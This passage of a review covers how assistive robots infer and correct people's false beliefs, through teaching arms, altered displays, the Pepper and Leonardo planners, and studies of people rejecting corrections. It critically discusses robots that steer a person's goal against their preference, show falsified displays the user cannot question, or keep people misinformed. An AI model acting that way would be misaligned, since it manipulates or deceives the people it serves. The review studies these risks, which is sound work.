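The researchers simulated a player keeping a lunar lander upright and an operator steering a robot arm with a lagging motor, which let them compare the inferred beliefs with the simulated people's actual beliefs. Some of the simulated people updated their beliefs after every observation, and others only when an observation surprised them enough. As the fitted model got better at predicting their commands, its estimates of their beliefs also became more accurate.

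The teaching robot corrected the learners' beliefs significantly faster than practice alone or random disturbances, and did about as well as a robot that knew the true learning rule. It stopped intervening once the beliefs were accurate, except with the arm operator who ignored small surprises. This learner's remaining error never produced a surprise large enough to change the belief, so the robot kept intervening.

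Tian and colleagues also simulated a person who wants to put an object in one of three trays and doesn't notice that only one has room. The robot's objective was to get the task done with little interference. When it accounted for the person's learning, it pushed harder at first, and the person switched to the tray with room and needed less help afterwards. A robot that assumed the person would never change pushed too weakly, then stopped pushing and carried out the person's commands.

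The researchers describe this as influencing the person's goal. It could equally be described as correcting a false belief about the trays, as they acknowledge in a footnote, because the person still intends to put the object somewhere it fits. The robot doesn't distinguish between the two, and the researchers assume that its choice is the right one. If the person had a good reason to prefer a full tray, the same method would still steer them away from it.

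### Ten people and a Jaco arm

The real arm was a Kinova Jaco with seven joints. Participants steered its hand across a table by pointing with an index finger at a webcam, and had to guide it to four targets in a diamond pattern. They first practised with the arm's normal behaviour. Software then gave the arm a bias in one of two directions, creating two "new" robots.

The researchers fitted the learning model to data from twelve people who learned to control the biased arms without help. Ten other people took part in the test. Each used one biased arm that taught and another that did not, with the order varied between participants. In between, they returned to the normal arm to reset their expectations. They made three attempts of about a minute each in each condition.

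The teaching arm first exaggerated its bias, which took it further off the path. Afterwards, the participants followed the path more closely than they did at the same stage with the other arm, when they kept weaving around the path.

The researchers couldn't measure what participants believed about the arm, so as a proxy they used the squared distance between the participant's command and the best command under the arm's true physics. By this measure, participants did significantly better with the teaching arm (F(1,19) = 12.943, p = 0.001). The difference between the arms may also have changed during the session, but that result was not significant (p = 0.098).

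Better commands are some evidence that a participant's beliefs have improved, but they aren't conclusive, because the participant might just be reacting to what the arm is doing. If it swings far to the left, most people will steer right, whether or not they have learned how it normally behaves. The robot was still contributing half of each command, and Tian and colleagues report no test with the teaching switched off. Such a test would show whether participants had learned to control the arm or only to respond to it while it was teaching them.

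Participants' ratings of how well they had performed and how well they understood the arm did not differ significantly between conditions (p = 0.689 and p = 0.299). Tian and colleagues suggest that a few minutes may be too short for people to notice an improvement. The Lunar Lander players, by contrast, rated their understanding of the physics much higher with an assistant that taught them nothing. Neither group's ratings are a good guide to what they learned.

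The robot also taught everyone as if they learned like the average person in the first group. Tian and colleagues warn that if people have a bias the model leaves out, such as planning only a moment ahead, the network will attribute its effects to their beliefs, and the robot may then influence them in unintended ways.

### When the operator has already learned

The assistant in Lunar Lander depends on the player's belief staying the same. Suppose Lena drives a robot arm whose joystick works backwards, so that pushing left moves the arm right. She doesn't know this on her first day, and an assistant of this kind infers her mistake and reverses her commands, which is internal-to-real transfer in its simplest form. Then a colleague tells her about the joystick. The next time she wants the arm to go left, she pushes right, but the assistant still reverses her command and the arm goes right.

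| What Lena believes | Assistant | To go left, she pushes | The arm goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The joystick is normal (false) | Off | Left | Right |
| The joystick is normal (false) | On | Left | Left |
| The joystick is reversed (true) | Off | Right | Left |
| The joystick is reversed (true) | On | Right | Right |

In the last row, Lena is right about the arm and gives the right command, and the arm goes wrong only because of the assistant's help. She may decide that her colleague was mistaken and go back to pushing left. Pushing left will work until someone uses the arm without the assistant, or until the assistant detects that she has learned.

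How soon the assistant detects that the operator has corrected her belief depends on whether it allows for learning. Suppose it knows where she is heading and expects her to push the wrong way by accident one time in ten. Each push then favours one belief over the other by 9 to 1. If the assistant starts the morning with a 5% chance that she has corrected her belief overnight, that chance rises to 32% after one push to the right, 81% after two and 97% after three. If it assumes that her belief never changes, it counts yesterday's pushes as evidence about what she believes today. After 50 pushes under the old belief, it would need 50 under the new one to consider the two equally likely. If it doesn't know where she is heading, a push to the right looks like a wish to go right, so it may never detect the change.

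Noticing quickly is also risky, because if the assistant stops reversing commands just as Lena goes back to pushing left, the arm goes the wrong way again. People who use brain–computer interfaces face a similar problem, because they adapt to the decoder that translates their brain activity while the decoder adapts to them. *From Neurons to Conversation* (2026), a review of such interfaces for speech, warns that rapid decoder updates can destabilize what a user has learned, and recommends cautious updates. It also cites models in which the best decoder is one that people can easily learn to use, even if another is more accurate on recorded data.

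When the person and the robot are both changing, it is also hard to tell what the person has learned. Waggoner (2026), in *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces*, argues that records of a person and a machine adapting together do not, in general, determine how the person adapts. Tian and colleagues partly avoided this problem by fitting their model to people who were learning without help.

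Surgeons have experienced something close to Lena's second morning. In keyhole surgery, the instrument pivots where it enters the abdomen, so when the surgeon's hand moves right, the tip moves left on the screen. This is called the "fulcrum effect". Flipping the image makes hand and tip appear to move the same way. Crothers and colleagues (1999), in *Experienced laparoscopic surgeons are automated to the "fulcrum effect"*, compared the normal and flipped images with 16 novices and 16 surgeons who had each done more than 50 such operations. Half of each group made practice incisions with the normal image and half with the flipped one, over ten one-minute periods.

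The flipped image helped the novices and made the surgeons significantly worse. But the surgeons improved rapidly over the ten periods, perhaps because the image was always flipped the same way, whereas an adaptive assistant changes its behavior. It is unclear how long such a setback usually lasts. Hewitson, Crossley and colleagues (2024), in *Sensorimotor Challenges in Minimally Invasive Surgery*, reviewed 31 papers and found that few reported how performance changed with practice.

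The benefit is uncertain even for novices. In *Camera realignment imposes a cost on laparoscopic performance*, realigning the camera slowed experts and non-experts by similar amounts, and it reduced the smoothness of non-experts' movements more. The paper suggests that realignment may mainly help people with little practice with the fulcrum effect.

### Changing what the operator sees

An assistant can also leave both the commands and the machine alone and change the display. The exaggerated tilt indicator in Reddy's dissertation is an example. It comes from Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2020), in *Assisted Perception*, which deals with people who misjudge the current state of the world rather than its dynamics. The assistant works out the true state as well as it can, then chooses what to display:

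display = the o that minimizes KL( assistant's belief ‖ belief the user would form on seeing o )

If a player reads every tilt as 60% of its true size, the assistant shows a 10-degree tilt as 16.7 degrees, so the player reads it as 10.

The assistant needs a model of how the user interprets the display so that it can predict what they will believe after seeing it. After each practice task, it asks the user what they were trying to do, then looks for the interpretation of the display that would make sense of their actions. Once it has this model, it no longer needs to know the user's goal, because an accurate belief about the state is useful for almost any goal.

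Twelve people tried the method on four tasks:

| Task | The user's difficulty | What the assistant showed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing a handwritten digit | Sees one row of pixels at a time | The most informative rows first | 74.2% correct, against 71.7% with rows in random order |
| Steering a racing car | The picture keeps freezing | A prediction of the current picture | Stayed on the road more |
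| Finding the way around a grid | Some objects are missing from the user's map | Landmarks that are on the map and occur in only one place | Reached the goal sooner |
| Keeping a lander level | Seems to underestimate tilt | An exaggerated tilt | Tilted less |

The researchers knew the user's difficulty in advance in the first two tasks, but the assistant had to learn it in the others. In the grid task, the researchers had left the objects off the map, so they could check what the assistant learned. It correctly learned that mentioning those objects didn't help users. However, the users only lacked knowledge of where the objects were and had no false beliefs about them.

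In the racing game, the assistant changed only the evidence the players acted on. They could see that the picture was late, so a warning would have told them nothing new, but they still steered as though it were current. The assistant did not take over either, because the car obeyed every steering command and the players chose where to go.

The evidence a display gives is sometimes false, and a person can't question it as they could a statement. A player who is told "you tend to underestimate tilt" can check the claim or disagree, but one who sees an indicator at 16.7 degrees has no reason to suspect that the true angle is 10. Reddy and colleagues assume that users keep reading the display the same way after the assistance begins. They add that when users did adapt, it tended to improve their performance.

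An assistant can also help by withholding information. The assistant in the grid did not mention nearby objects so that it could point out a more useful one. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) finds that even an assistant that fully shares a person's goals must sometimes block some information to communicate something more important.

As with the Jaco arm, nobody could measure the users' beliefs directly. The researchers could measure beliefs in a simulation of a person finding their way through a house, where the assistant raised the typical probability the person gave to their true position from about 18% to 49%. For real users, Reddy and colleagues say they don't know whether more accurate beliefs caused the improvement. The lander players also always played the unassisted games first, so practice may explain some of their improvement, although their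 performance improved sharply just when the assistance began.

### Does help get in the way of learning?

Tian's arm and the altered displays are meant to leave people with better beliefs. But an arm that steers correctly for its operator might also teach them something, by giving them experience of correct movements. Motor learning researchers have long argued about whether people learn this way. Much of their evidence comes from haptic guidance, in which a machine physically guides a person's limbs.

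According to the guidance hypothesis, people who practise with guidance come to rely on it and fail to learn the movement. *Learning a locomotor task* found little evidence that people learn better with robotic guidance than by practising without help. People may also adapt to the guidance as if it were part of the task. *Haptic Guidance Needs to Be Intuitive Not Just Informative* cites evidence of aftereffects that interfere with performance when the guidance stops. Lena's return to pushing left would be an error of this kind.

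Guidance has helped in other studies. In *A robotic wheelchair trainer*, a joystick that guided children's hands helped them learn to steer a real wheelchair. The paper suggests that guidance may be especially good for teaching timing, such as when to start a turn. *Real-time motion force-feedback system with predictive-vision for improving motor accuracy* cites an experiment in which a device guided the timing of novice golfers' wrist movements, and the golfers retained that timing seven days later.

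Skill and the type of task may explain much of the disagreement. *Promoting Motor Variability During Robotic Assistance Enhances Motor Learning of Dynamic Tasks* summarizes earlier findings that guidance helped less skilled people and the learning of simple, rather artificial tasks, but hampered more skilled people and the learning of tasks with dynamics. Carrying a cup of coffee is a task with dynamics, because the coffee moves too. Guidance may hide how the coffee responds and prevent people from trying different movements. In *Haptic training*, Basalp, Wolf and Marchal-Crespo (2021) also attribute the field's inconclusive results to differences in tasks, devices, skill levels and study designs.

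The forces people feel while the robot helps them may also affect how well they learn. In *Towards functional robotic training*, Özen, Buetler and Marchal-Crespo (2022) found that people learned such tasks better when the robot let them feel the forces from a virtual object, and worse when it supported the weight of their arm.

Some trainers make errors larger, as Tian's arm did. *It Pays to Go Off-Track* reports that this helped people learn to trace a curve. *Review of control strategies for robotic movement training after neurologic injury* reports that practice with enlarged errors produced short-term improvements in reaching and walking after a stroke, while practice without them did not. It was not known whether those improvements would last.

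In *Proximal State Nudging*, Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence on shared autonomy. They tested people with the assistance switched off, which Tian and colleagues had not reported doing. Thirty people drove a simulated racing car and another thirty practised parallel parking. For each task, ten people practised alone, ten used ordinary shared control in which the machine contributed 80% of the input, and ten used an assistant designed for learning. This assistant steers people towards situations where help makes the most difference to their performance, on the theory that these are neither too easy nor too hard. It then reduces its help there so that people can see the effects of their own actions.

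In the race, people who practised with the learning assistant improved their unassisted lap times about five times as much as those who practised with ordinary shared control. People who practised alone improved their lap times the most, but they also crashed about twice as often during practice, and their driving became less smooth and less like an expert's than that of people with the learning assistant. In the parking task, the learning assistant had a clear advantage mainly when the car started at an unfamiliar angle, and ordinary shared control was the safest way to practise.

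These results suggest that constant help with steering can slow learning, at least over a few attempts. Srivastava and colleagues think people may credit a good result to their own wrong input, as the Lunar Lander players may have done. Practice lasted only two laps or four parking attempts, and nobody came back later for another test. The experiment measured how much beginners improved, so it doesn't show that help makes skilled people worse.

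### Who gains from being taught

Teaching makes most sense for people who will sometimes have to manage without the assistant, such as a driver whose automation may fail or a surgeon who works with different equipment. It also suits people whose goal is the skill itself, including racing drivers and stroke patients who can still recover movement. The lessons should change as the learner improves. In *The Role of Haptic Interactions with Robots for Promoting Motor Learning*, Beckers and Marchal-Crespo recommend matching the training to the learner's initial skill and the task. A beginner may need guidance at first to practise safely, while an experienced surgeon may do best with no correction.

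Someone who will use a machine once, for five minutes, gains little from a lesson, so the assistant may as well work around their error. It is also better for the assistant to keep compensating when the difficulty isn't a false belief that experience can change. For example, the racing players already knew about the delay, and a wheelchair user may know which puff to give on the control straw but be unable to give it reliably.

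For people with permanent motor impairments, the help also has to be dependable. In *An adaptive closed-loop ECoG decoder for long-term and stable bimanual control* (2022), a person with tetraplegia used brain implants to control an exoskeleton for 167 days without anyone recalibrating the decoder. Because the decoder stayed the same, whatever the user learned about it remained true.

Someone with a permanent impairment can still have false beliefs. A new wheelchair user may puff too softly because of fatigue and also be wrong about what a soft puff does. An assistant can keep correcting the weak puffs for years, but it should also teach the user what each puff does, or at least check occasionally whether they have learned this on their own.

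## A kitchen robot that can inform the person or move the object

Alice's mistake about the bowl is easier to correct than an operator's mistaken idea of how a robot arm moves, because Pepper can tell her where the bowl is or put it back. *Proactive Robotic Assistance via Theory of Mind*, by Maayan Shvo and five colleagues, describes a program that finds both solutions. The program tracks what each person has seen, infers what Alice wants and how she plans to get it, and works out a plan that would succeed. It then looks for something Pepper can do so that Pepper and Alice agree on which plan will work.

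### Who saw the bowl move

Pepper's software reduces the camera footage to seven kinds of event: someone picks an object up, puts it down, opens or closes a cabinet, enters or leaves the room, or turns to look another way. After each event, the software updates its own record of the kitchen and a separate record of what each person believes. A person learns of an action only if they are in the kitchen when it happens.

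| Where the bowl is | Before Bob moves it | After Bob moves it |
|---|---|---|
| According to Pepper | Cabinet 1 | Cabinet 2 |
| According to Bob, as Pepper sees it | Cabinet 1 | Cabinet 2 |
| According to Alice, as Pepper sees it | Cabinet 1 | Cabinet 1 |

A person can be in the room and still miss a change. In another of the team's scenarios, Alice plugs in her phone, unplugs it to take a call and sits down with her back to the charger. Bob then comes in and takes the charger away. Pepper estimates from Alice's posture which quarter of the room she is facing. Because she is facing away from the charger, the program does not update its record of what she believes about it.

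To store the last row of the table, the program needs a logic that allows false beliefs. Logicians often describe what a person believes by listing the situations, or "possible worlds", that the person hasn't ruled out. The person believes whatever is true in all of them. Alice has ruled out every world in which the bowl isn't in Cabinet 1, including the real one.

The program uses a logic called KD45, which permits this. Writing Bφ for "Alice believes φ", it has four rules:

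- K: if Bφ and B(φ → ψ), then Bψ. She draws the consequences of what she believes.
- D: if Bφ, then not B(not φ). Her beliefs don't contradict each other.
- 4: if Bφ, then BBφ. She is aware of what she believes.
- 5: if not Bφ, then B(not Bφ). She is aware of what she doesn't believe.

Some earlier robot planners used a logic called S5, which adds the rule that if Bφ, then φ is true. This suits knowledge, because nobody can know something false. But the rule also means that Alice can never rule out the real world. An S5 planner could describe her as knowing that the bowl is in Cabinet 2 or as unsure which cabinet it is in, but not as wrongly sure that it is in Cabinet 1. It would therefore have no basis for predicting that she would go straight to Cabinet 1.

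Pepper's planner also simplifies beliefs in ways that KD45 doesn't require. It stores them as a list of single facts, so it can't represent Alice believing that the bowl is in one of two cabinets but not knowing which. It can't represent degrees of belief either.

### Alice's plan and a better one

Alice comes back and takes the can of soup from Cabinet 3. The program has a list of her possible goals. Soup requires a bowl and a can, while coffee requires coffee, creamer, sugar and a mug. For each goal, the program compares the most efficient plans that include what Alice has just done with the most efficient plans overall.

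Suppose that everything for coffee is in a fourth cabinet. Making coffee then takes five actions, one to open the cabinet and four to take things out. Alice has already opened Cabinet 3 and taken the can. If she wants coffee, those two actions were wasted and the total is seven. Neither was wasted if she wants soup, so the program infers that she wants soup.

Pepper also plans from Alice's point of view, so it infers that she plans to open Cabinet 1 and take out the bowl. Shvo, Klassen and colleagues (2020) had developed this kind of inference in *Epistemic Plan Recognition*. Pepper infers Alice's goal from the can and her belief from her absence, so it can predict that she will reach for Cabinet 1.

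The program then solves Alice's problem again using Pepper's record of the kitchen. It allows only actions that Alice could take, and finds that she should open Cabinet 2 and take out the bowl.

By this point the program has selected one goal and one plan for Alice. Unlike the calculation in the introduction, it assigns no probabilities, so it can't take into account the chance that it has misunderstood her before it acts.

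### Two ways to agree, and a bad third

Pepper and Alice now disagree about both plans. To find out why, the program works backwards from the goal to the facts each plan depends on. Alice's plan depends on the bowl being in Cabinet 1, and Pepper's on it being in Cabinet 2.

The program looks for actions after which the disagreement, or "discrepancy", is gone. For each plan π, one of these must hold:

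- Pepper believes that π will work, and believes that Alice believes it too.
- Pepper believes that π will fail, and believes that Alice believes it too.

The program treats this as a goal like any other and gives it to a standard planner. The table shows what each course of action would achieve.

| What Pepper does | Alice's plan (Cabinet 1) | Pepper's plan (Cabinet 2) | Result for Alice |
|---|---|---|---|
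| Nothing | Pepper: fails. Alice: works | Pepper: works. Alice: fails | Finds Cabinet 1 empty and has to search |
| Tells her the bowl is in Cabinet 2, not Cabinet 1 | Both: fails | Both: works | Gets the bowl from Cabinet 2 |
| Moves the bowl back to Cabinet 1 | Both: works | Both: fails | Gets the bowl from Cabinet 1 |
| Tells her it isn't in Cabinet 1, and moves it somewhere else | Both: fails | Both: fails | Has to search |

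In the last row, Pepper and Alice fully agree because Pepper has made sure that neither plan works. Alice already thought that the bowl wasn't in Cabinet 2, and that belief is now true. This satisfies the stated goal, which requires agreement but doesn't require that Alice get her soup.

The researchers rule this out by requiring that the list include at least one plan that Pepper believes will work and believes Alice also expects to work. Telling her where the bowl is and moving it back both meet this condition, but hiding it does not.

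Pepper also has to reach agreement with Alice about the second plan on the list, the one that works, so it has to tell her where the bowl is. The original version of the method, described in *Resolving Misconceptions about the Plans of Agents via Theory of Mind* (Shvo, Klassen and McIlraith, 2022), handles one plan at a time. In the paper's example, a rescue worker wants a medical kit and thinks it is in room A, when it is in room B. An assistant can end the disagreement by telling him that the kit isn't in room A. He then knows that his plan will fail, but not where to look instead.

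But the added condition also excludes a good way to help. Suppose Pepper takes the bowl out of Cabinet 2 and hands it to Alice. She can make her soup, yet neither plan on the list works any more, because each involves taking the bowl out of a cabinet. The program's test therefore rates handing her the bowl no better than hiding it, although most infants helped the man with the caterpillar by handing it to him. To allow this kind of help, the list would need to include plans that start with the bowl already in her hands.

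### Leonardo and the cookies

An earlier robot, Leonardo, gave a mistaken person access to what he wanted. Science News' *Body In Mind* describes a demonstration at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which the researcher Matt Berlin puts cookies in one of two boxes and leaves. An intruder moves them to the other box and closes both. Only Leonardo can unlock the boxes, by pressing buttons on a panel. When Berlin returns, he tries the original box and asks the robot to unlock it, but Leonardo unlocks the one that now holds the cookies.

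Like Pepper, Leonardo keeps a separate set of beliefs for the person, but it forms them with the same software that builds its own beliefs from its sensors. *An Embodied Cognition Approach to Mindreading Skills for Socially Intelligent Robots* (Breazeal, Gray and Berlin, 2009) describes how Leonardo estimates what the person can see from where they are standing and runs that view through the software. To recognize what the person is doing, the robot maps their posture onto its own joints and looks for a matching action of its own.

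This design follows simulation theory, which holds that people understand others by using their own minds as a model. The robot represents its own beliefs and the person's in the same form, so the software can compare them directly. Breazeal and colleagues note that many earlier systems recognized plans by matching actions to a library of recipes. Such systems can't handle misconceptions because they don't represent the beliefs that led the person to choose a recipe.

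Leonardo's help also corrects Berlin's false belief, because Berlin sees the cookies when the other box opens. When Pepper moves the bowl back, however, Alice sees nothing unusual.

### How the planner chooses

In Pepper's program, telling the person and moving the object are equally good solutions, so choosing between them requires another criterion. In the 2022 experiments with the original method, the planner chose whichever took fewer actions. Telling the worker takes one action, while moving the medical kit takes four: go to room B, pick up the kit, go to room A and put it down.

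The experiments covered standard planning problems, such as moving crates and driving packages around. In problems where one agent was wrong about the world, solutions that used communication averaged 2 or 3 actions, and solutions that changed the world averaged 5 to 8. Overall, the planner communicated in 74% of the problems. Shvo and colleagues attribute this to how they wrote the problems, in which telling someone something usually took a single action. The planner would have communicated less often if speaking had taken more actions or moving things had taken fewer, so the 74% figure doesn't measure which kind of help is better for people.

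Users of the method can add conditions. The researchers suggest one that would protect other people's plans, which would matter if Bob intended to come back for the bowl. They also define two stricter versions of the goal, for designers who want a robot always to correct people or always to work around their errors. The first requires the helper to bring the person's belief into line with its own, either by speaking or by showing, for instance by opening a box in front of someone to demonstrate that it is unlocked. The second requires the helper to come to share the person's view that the plan will work, normally by changing the world until it does.

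The method can also handle beliefs about beliefs. If Mary wrongly thinks that the rescue worker knows where the kit is, the assistant can tell her what he actually believes, so that she no longer expects him to go to the right room. But the calculation soon becomes slow, taking about 2 seconds in the medical-kit problems with two agents and 26 minutes with five agents and more deeply nested beliefs. Some of the other five-agent problems used up the computer's 32 gigabytes of memory.

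Shvo and colleagues tested the corrections on 40 people recruited online, who played members of an emergency team. In the first scenario, the instructions led participants to believe that a supply tent was at the east end of the base, when it was at the west end. None made a workable plan at first, but all 40 did after a virtual assistant told them where the tent was. In the second scenario, participants had to predict a teammate's plan, and the share who got it right rose from 5% to 95%.

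These results show that the planner picks out the information people need. They provide little evidence about correcting beliefs that people have formed for themselves, because the experimenters had just given the participants their beliefs and the participants had no reason to defend them. The planner also assumes that people believe what the assistant tells them, but people sometimes don't believe a real robot.

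### What viewers thought of Pepper

The Pepper team asked people to watch videos of Pepper in three scenarios and rate the robot. The kitchen scenario is much like the one with Alice and the soup, but it uses a large bag of chips because Pepper's vision software had trouble with the can. The charger scenario ends with Pepper fetching a spare charger from the bedroom to replace the one Bob took. In the corridor scenario, someone is about to share a secret about Eve's birthday party, thinking that Eve has gone. Pepper can see that she is just outside the open door, looking for something in her bag, so it closes the door.

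One group rated the robot that reasons about beliefs, and another rated a comparison version, both using a questionnaire with four scales of four questions each. The researchers report the results as ranks, which imply 39 people in the first group and 41 in the second. From the ranks, we can also calculate how often a randomly chosen rating from the first group would be higher than one from the second, counting ties as half. A figure of 50% would mean no difference.

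| Scale | Charger | Kitchen | Corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizes what people think | 77% | 81% | 79% |
| Predicts what people think | 73% | 74% | 76% |
| Adapts to what people think | 83% | 82% | 80% |
| Is helpful | 80% | 86% | 78% |

All twelve differences are significant (p < 0.001). But the raters were watching someone else be helped, and they could see the whole situation, including the mistake. Alice might feel differently about a robot that moves things in her living room without telling her.

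The study also doesn't show whether people would rather have a robot correct their errors or work around them. Pepper could have told Alice about the spare charger, or sent a message to say that Eve was at the door. In both of those videos it changed the situation instead, and no group saw a version in which it gave the person the information.

The videos were partly staged, because Pepper is too clumsy to handle most objects. To make the charger video, the researchers programmed the robot to lean towards the outlet and lift its arm, stopped the camera, put the charger in its hand and started filming again. In the corridor scene, they closed the door themselves. Because the room had poor acoustics, they also recorded Pepper's lines in a distorted human voice. The planning software ran in real time, at under a second per cycle, but on simplified versions of the scenes. In the corridor scene,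 the researchers gave it the goal of keeping the secret from Eve, so it didn't have to infer that goal.

So the ratings apply to a robot that reasons as Pepper does and also has working hands.

### When the robot is the one who is mistaken

The team also measured how much Pepper helped simulated people. They used the three home scenarios, 15 problems with medical kits, 15 with secrets in a corridor and 30 with crates or packages. In the search problems, a simulated person whose plan fails searches the whole room, then the nearest other room, and so on until they find the object.

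The measure of helpfulness compares the cost of reaching the goal without the robot and with it. Freedman and Williams (2020), in *Helpfulness as a Key Metric of Human-Robot Collaboration*, set out such a measure with two co-authors:

helpfulness = cost for the person alone − cost for the person and robot together

In one example, a person needs nine steps to make a blueberry pie alone and six with a robot, because the robot can heat the oven while the person fetches the butter. The robot's helpfulness is 3, the number of steps saved, or a third of the original nine.

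In one condition of the Pepper simulations, the robot had false beliefs and could send the person to the wrong place. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a worker would need 8 steps to find a medical kit without help. If Pepper tells him the right room, the total is 4 steps including the message, so Pepper's helpfulness is 8 − 4 = 4. If Pepper sends him to a distant room where the kit has never been, the total might be 13 steps, and its helpfulness would be 8 − 13 = −5, which means he would have needed fewer steps without the robot.

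Pepper's program can't detect this kind of error because it only compares Alice's beliefs with its own. Suppose Bob comes back and returns the bowl to Cabinet 1 while Pepper is in another room. Alice's belief is now true and Pepper's is false, but the program finds the same disagreement as before, so it may tell her to look in Cabinet 2. Telling her doesn't test Pepper's belief, but if Pepper tried to move the bowl instead, it would find Cabinet 2 empty and discover its mistake.

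The corridor problems give a different kind of extreme result, in which Pepper's helpfulness is infinite. Once Eve has overheard the secret, nobody can make her forget it, so the person who whispers it can never reach the goal of keeping it from her. The measure assigns infinite cost to an unreachable goal, and Pepper can prevent the mistake at a small finite cost.

This measure correctly gives a warning more value when the mistake can't be undone. Alice can recover from opening the wrong cabinet by searching a little longer. But the measure doesn't account for how much the goal matters, so saving a birthday surprise scores higher than saving someone hours of searching for a medical kit.

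Whether a robot should inform or act can also depend on whose effort is counted. Freedman and Williams warn that if only the person's effort counts and the robot could do the job alone, the most helpful robot does everything and the person has an incentive to be lazy. By that standard, Pepper should bring the worker the kit. If the robot's steps count as much as the worker's, a short message will usually be better.

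### Keeping the mistake from arising

Pepper responds to a false belief only after someone has formed it. In *Anticipating False Beliefs and Planning Pertinent Reactions in Human-Aware Task Planning* (Favier, Shekhar and Alami, 2023), a robot checks in advance for false beliefs that its own actions would cause.

In the example, a robot and a person cook pasta together. The robot has to turn on the stove and clean the counter, the person has to fetch the pasta from the next room, and either of them can salt the water. If the person fetches the pasta first, the robot could finish its own tasks and salt the water in the meantime. When the person returns, they can see that the stove is on but not that the water is salted, so they may believe that nobody has salted it and add salt again.

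The planner separates facts that people can observe at any time from facts they learn only by watching the action that causes them. It uses this distinction to predict what the person will believe at each point in the plan. If a false belief would interfere with the shared task, the robot can either correct it or prevent it. For example, it can tell the person that it has salted the water, or it can wait to add the salt until they are back and can watch, so that the false belief never arises and the robot doesn't need to tell them.

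The person may also not know that the robot has cleaned the counter, but this doesn't affect the pasta, so the robot doesn't mention it. Favier and colleagues want to minimize communication because redundant messages can be annoying.

They also object that the method of Shvo, Klassen and McIlraith takes people's plans and beliefs as given, and treats people as if the planner could control them. This objection only partly applies to the Pepper program, which infers Alice's plan from what she does. Favier's planner prepares a plan for each choice the person might make, such as salting the water first or fetching the pasta first. It needs a model of the tasks the person might carry out, and it must be able to foresee when they will be away, so it can't plan around an unexpected phone call.

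### Explaining or conforming

People can also be mistaken about the robot itself. Someone who doesn't know that a floor is unsafe may think that a robot is taking a pointless detour. The robot can explain the detour, or it can behave as the person expects, though it then does its work less well. Researchers call behaviour that matches a person's expectations "explicable".

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, give a method for combining the two. The planner has its own model of the task and a second model of what the person thinks the robot can do. It looks for a plan and an explanation E that minimize

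|E| + α × (cost of the plan − cost of the robot's best plan)

Here |E| is the number of changes the explanation makes to the person's model, and α sets how much a unit of wasted effort counts relative to one more change. The robot must be able to carry out the plan, and the plan must be the best one according to the person's model after the explanation.

Suppose a robot carries linen across a hospital, and its supervisor, Nadia, expects it to take the main corridor, which takes 11 minutes. She doesn't know that it can now climb a ramp, which would cut the trip to 8 minutes, or that it can open the door at the top, which would cut it further to 6. The last three columns show the formula's value for different values of α, with the lowest in bold.

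| What the robot explains | Trip | Minutes lost | α = 0.2 | α = 0.4 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11 minutes | 5 | **1.0** | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| The ramp | 8 minutes | 2 | 1.4 | **1.8** | 3.0 |
| The ramp and the door | 6 minutes | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | **2.0** |

With a low α, the robot takes the route Nadia expects and tells her nothing. With a high α, it explains everything and takes the fastest route. With an intermediate α, it explains the ramp but not the door. Chakraborti and colleagues suggest an intermediate α for a robot that has just had a software update, so that it doesn't alarm its user with many new movements at once. A rover on Mars or a robot in a collapsed building may need a low α because it has little bandwidth for explanations. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) calls this approach "balanced planning".

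Conforming resembles moving the bowl back, since both make the person's expectations come true and nobody has to correct them. But after Pepper moves the bowl, Alice is right about where it is. When the robot conforms, Nadia still thinks it can't climb the ramp, so the robot will lose 5 minutes on every trip until someone tells her it can.

In this model, Nadia only watches. The formula measures how much her false belief hinders the robot but leaves out anything she might do because of it, such as sending a porter up the ramp with a load the robot could have carried. It also leaves out the effort she needs to follow an explanation. It assumes that the planner knows her beliefs from the start and that she accepts each new fact as soon as the robot explains it.

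## When people reject a robot's correction

Pepper's planner and Chakraborti's both treat a correction as complete once the robot has spoken. Once told, Alice goes to Cabinet 2 and Nadia believes in the ramp. *Can You Handle The Truth?* (Hellou, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which a real Pepper corrected 50 people who had real false beliefs. Eight accepted the correction and 42 did not.

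### Three balls in three boxes

Each participant drew a slip of paper showing three colours in order, such as green, blue, red. An experimenter put a ball of each colour into its own box while the participant watched. While the participant was out of the room filling in a questionnaire, the experimenter swapped two of the balls. Pepper had to work out the order on the slip. The participant asked for one ball at a time, and Pepper pointed to a box.

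Suppose the red and green balls have changed places. The participant asks for green and insists on the box where they saw it go in. With 48 participants, Pepper complied, so it took red to be the first colour and ended up with red, blue, green. With the other 50, Pepper told the participant that they were mistaken, and the participant could accept or dismiss the correction. If they dismissed it, Pepper carried on and reached the same wrong answer.

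When the participants rated Pepper afterwards, the two groups did not differ significantly in how much they trusted its performance (p = 0.436) or its morals (p = 0.753), or in how warm (p = 0.748) or competent (p = 0.278) they found it. They also gave similar answers when asked whether Pepper had considered their initial belief, helped them understand the change and followed their instructions.

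These results leave open whether correcting people changes what they think of a robot. With about 50 people in each group, a study will more often than not miss a difference of a third of a standard deviation. Most of the corrected group had also rejected the correction, so they may have thought the robot they were rating had made a mistake.

The eight people who accepted Pepper's correction trusted its morals more than the 42 who refused, by 1.75 points. They also rated it higher for following their instructions, which is odd, because Pepper had contradicted all 50 people and then gone along with the 42 who refused. Perhaps the eight judged Pepper by whether it found the ball they wanted, much as the Lunar Lander players judged their assistant by where the craft went. Hellou and colleagues suggest that a successful correction may increase moral trust. But people who already trusted the robot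 were probably more likely to accept its correction, and eight is a very small group.

The researchers base their explanation of the refusals mainly on participants' comments. Many were sceptical of Pepper's help, and some were "surprised and suspicious" when it corrected them. Others trusted the experimenter more than the robot. Several said that Pepper should have explained what might have happened to the balls. Participants who accepted the correction often mentioned the precision of technology. The researchers conclude that a robot has to be persuasive as well as right.

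### What the participants had to go on

The 42 may have been reasonable, since they had watched the balls go into the boxes a few minutes earlier and nobody had told them about a swap. Pepper corrected them verbally but gave no evidence. It did not open the right box, and the participants were not meant to open one either. The researchers excluded one person who did, because opening the box revealed where the balls were before Pepper could give its correction.

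The table uses invented numbers to show two people who doubt Pepper for different reasons. Maya is sure of what she saw and thinks Pepper is usually right. Tom is less sure that nobody has touched the balls, but he has little trust in Pepper.

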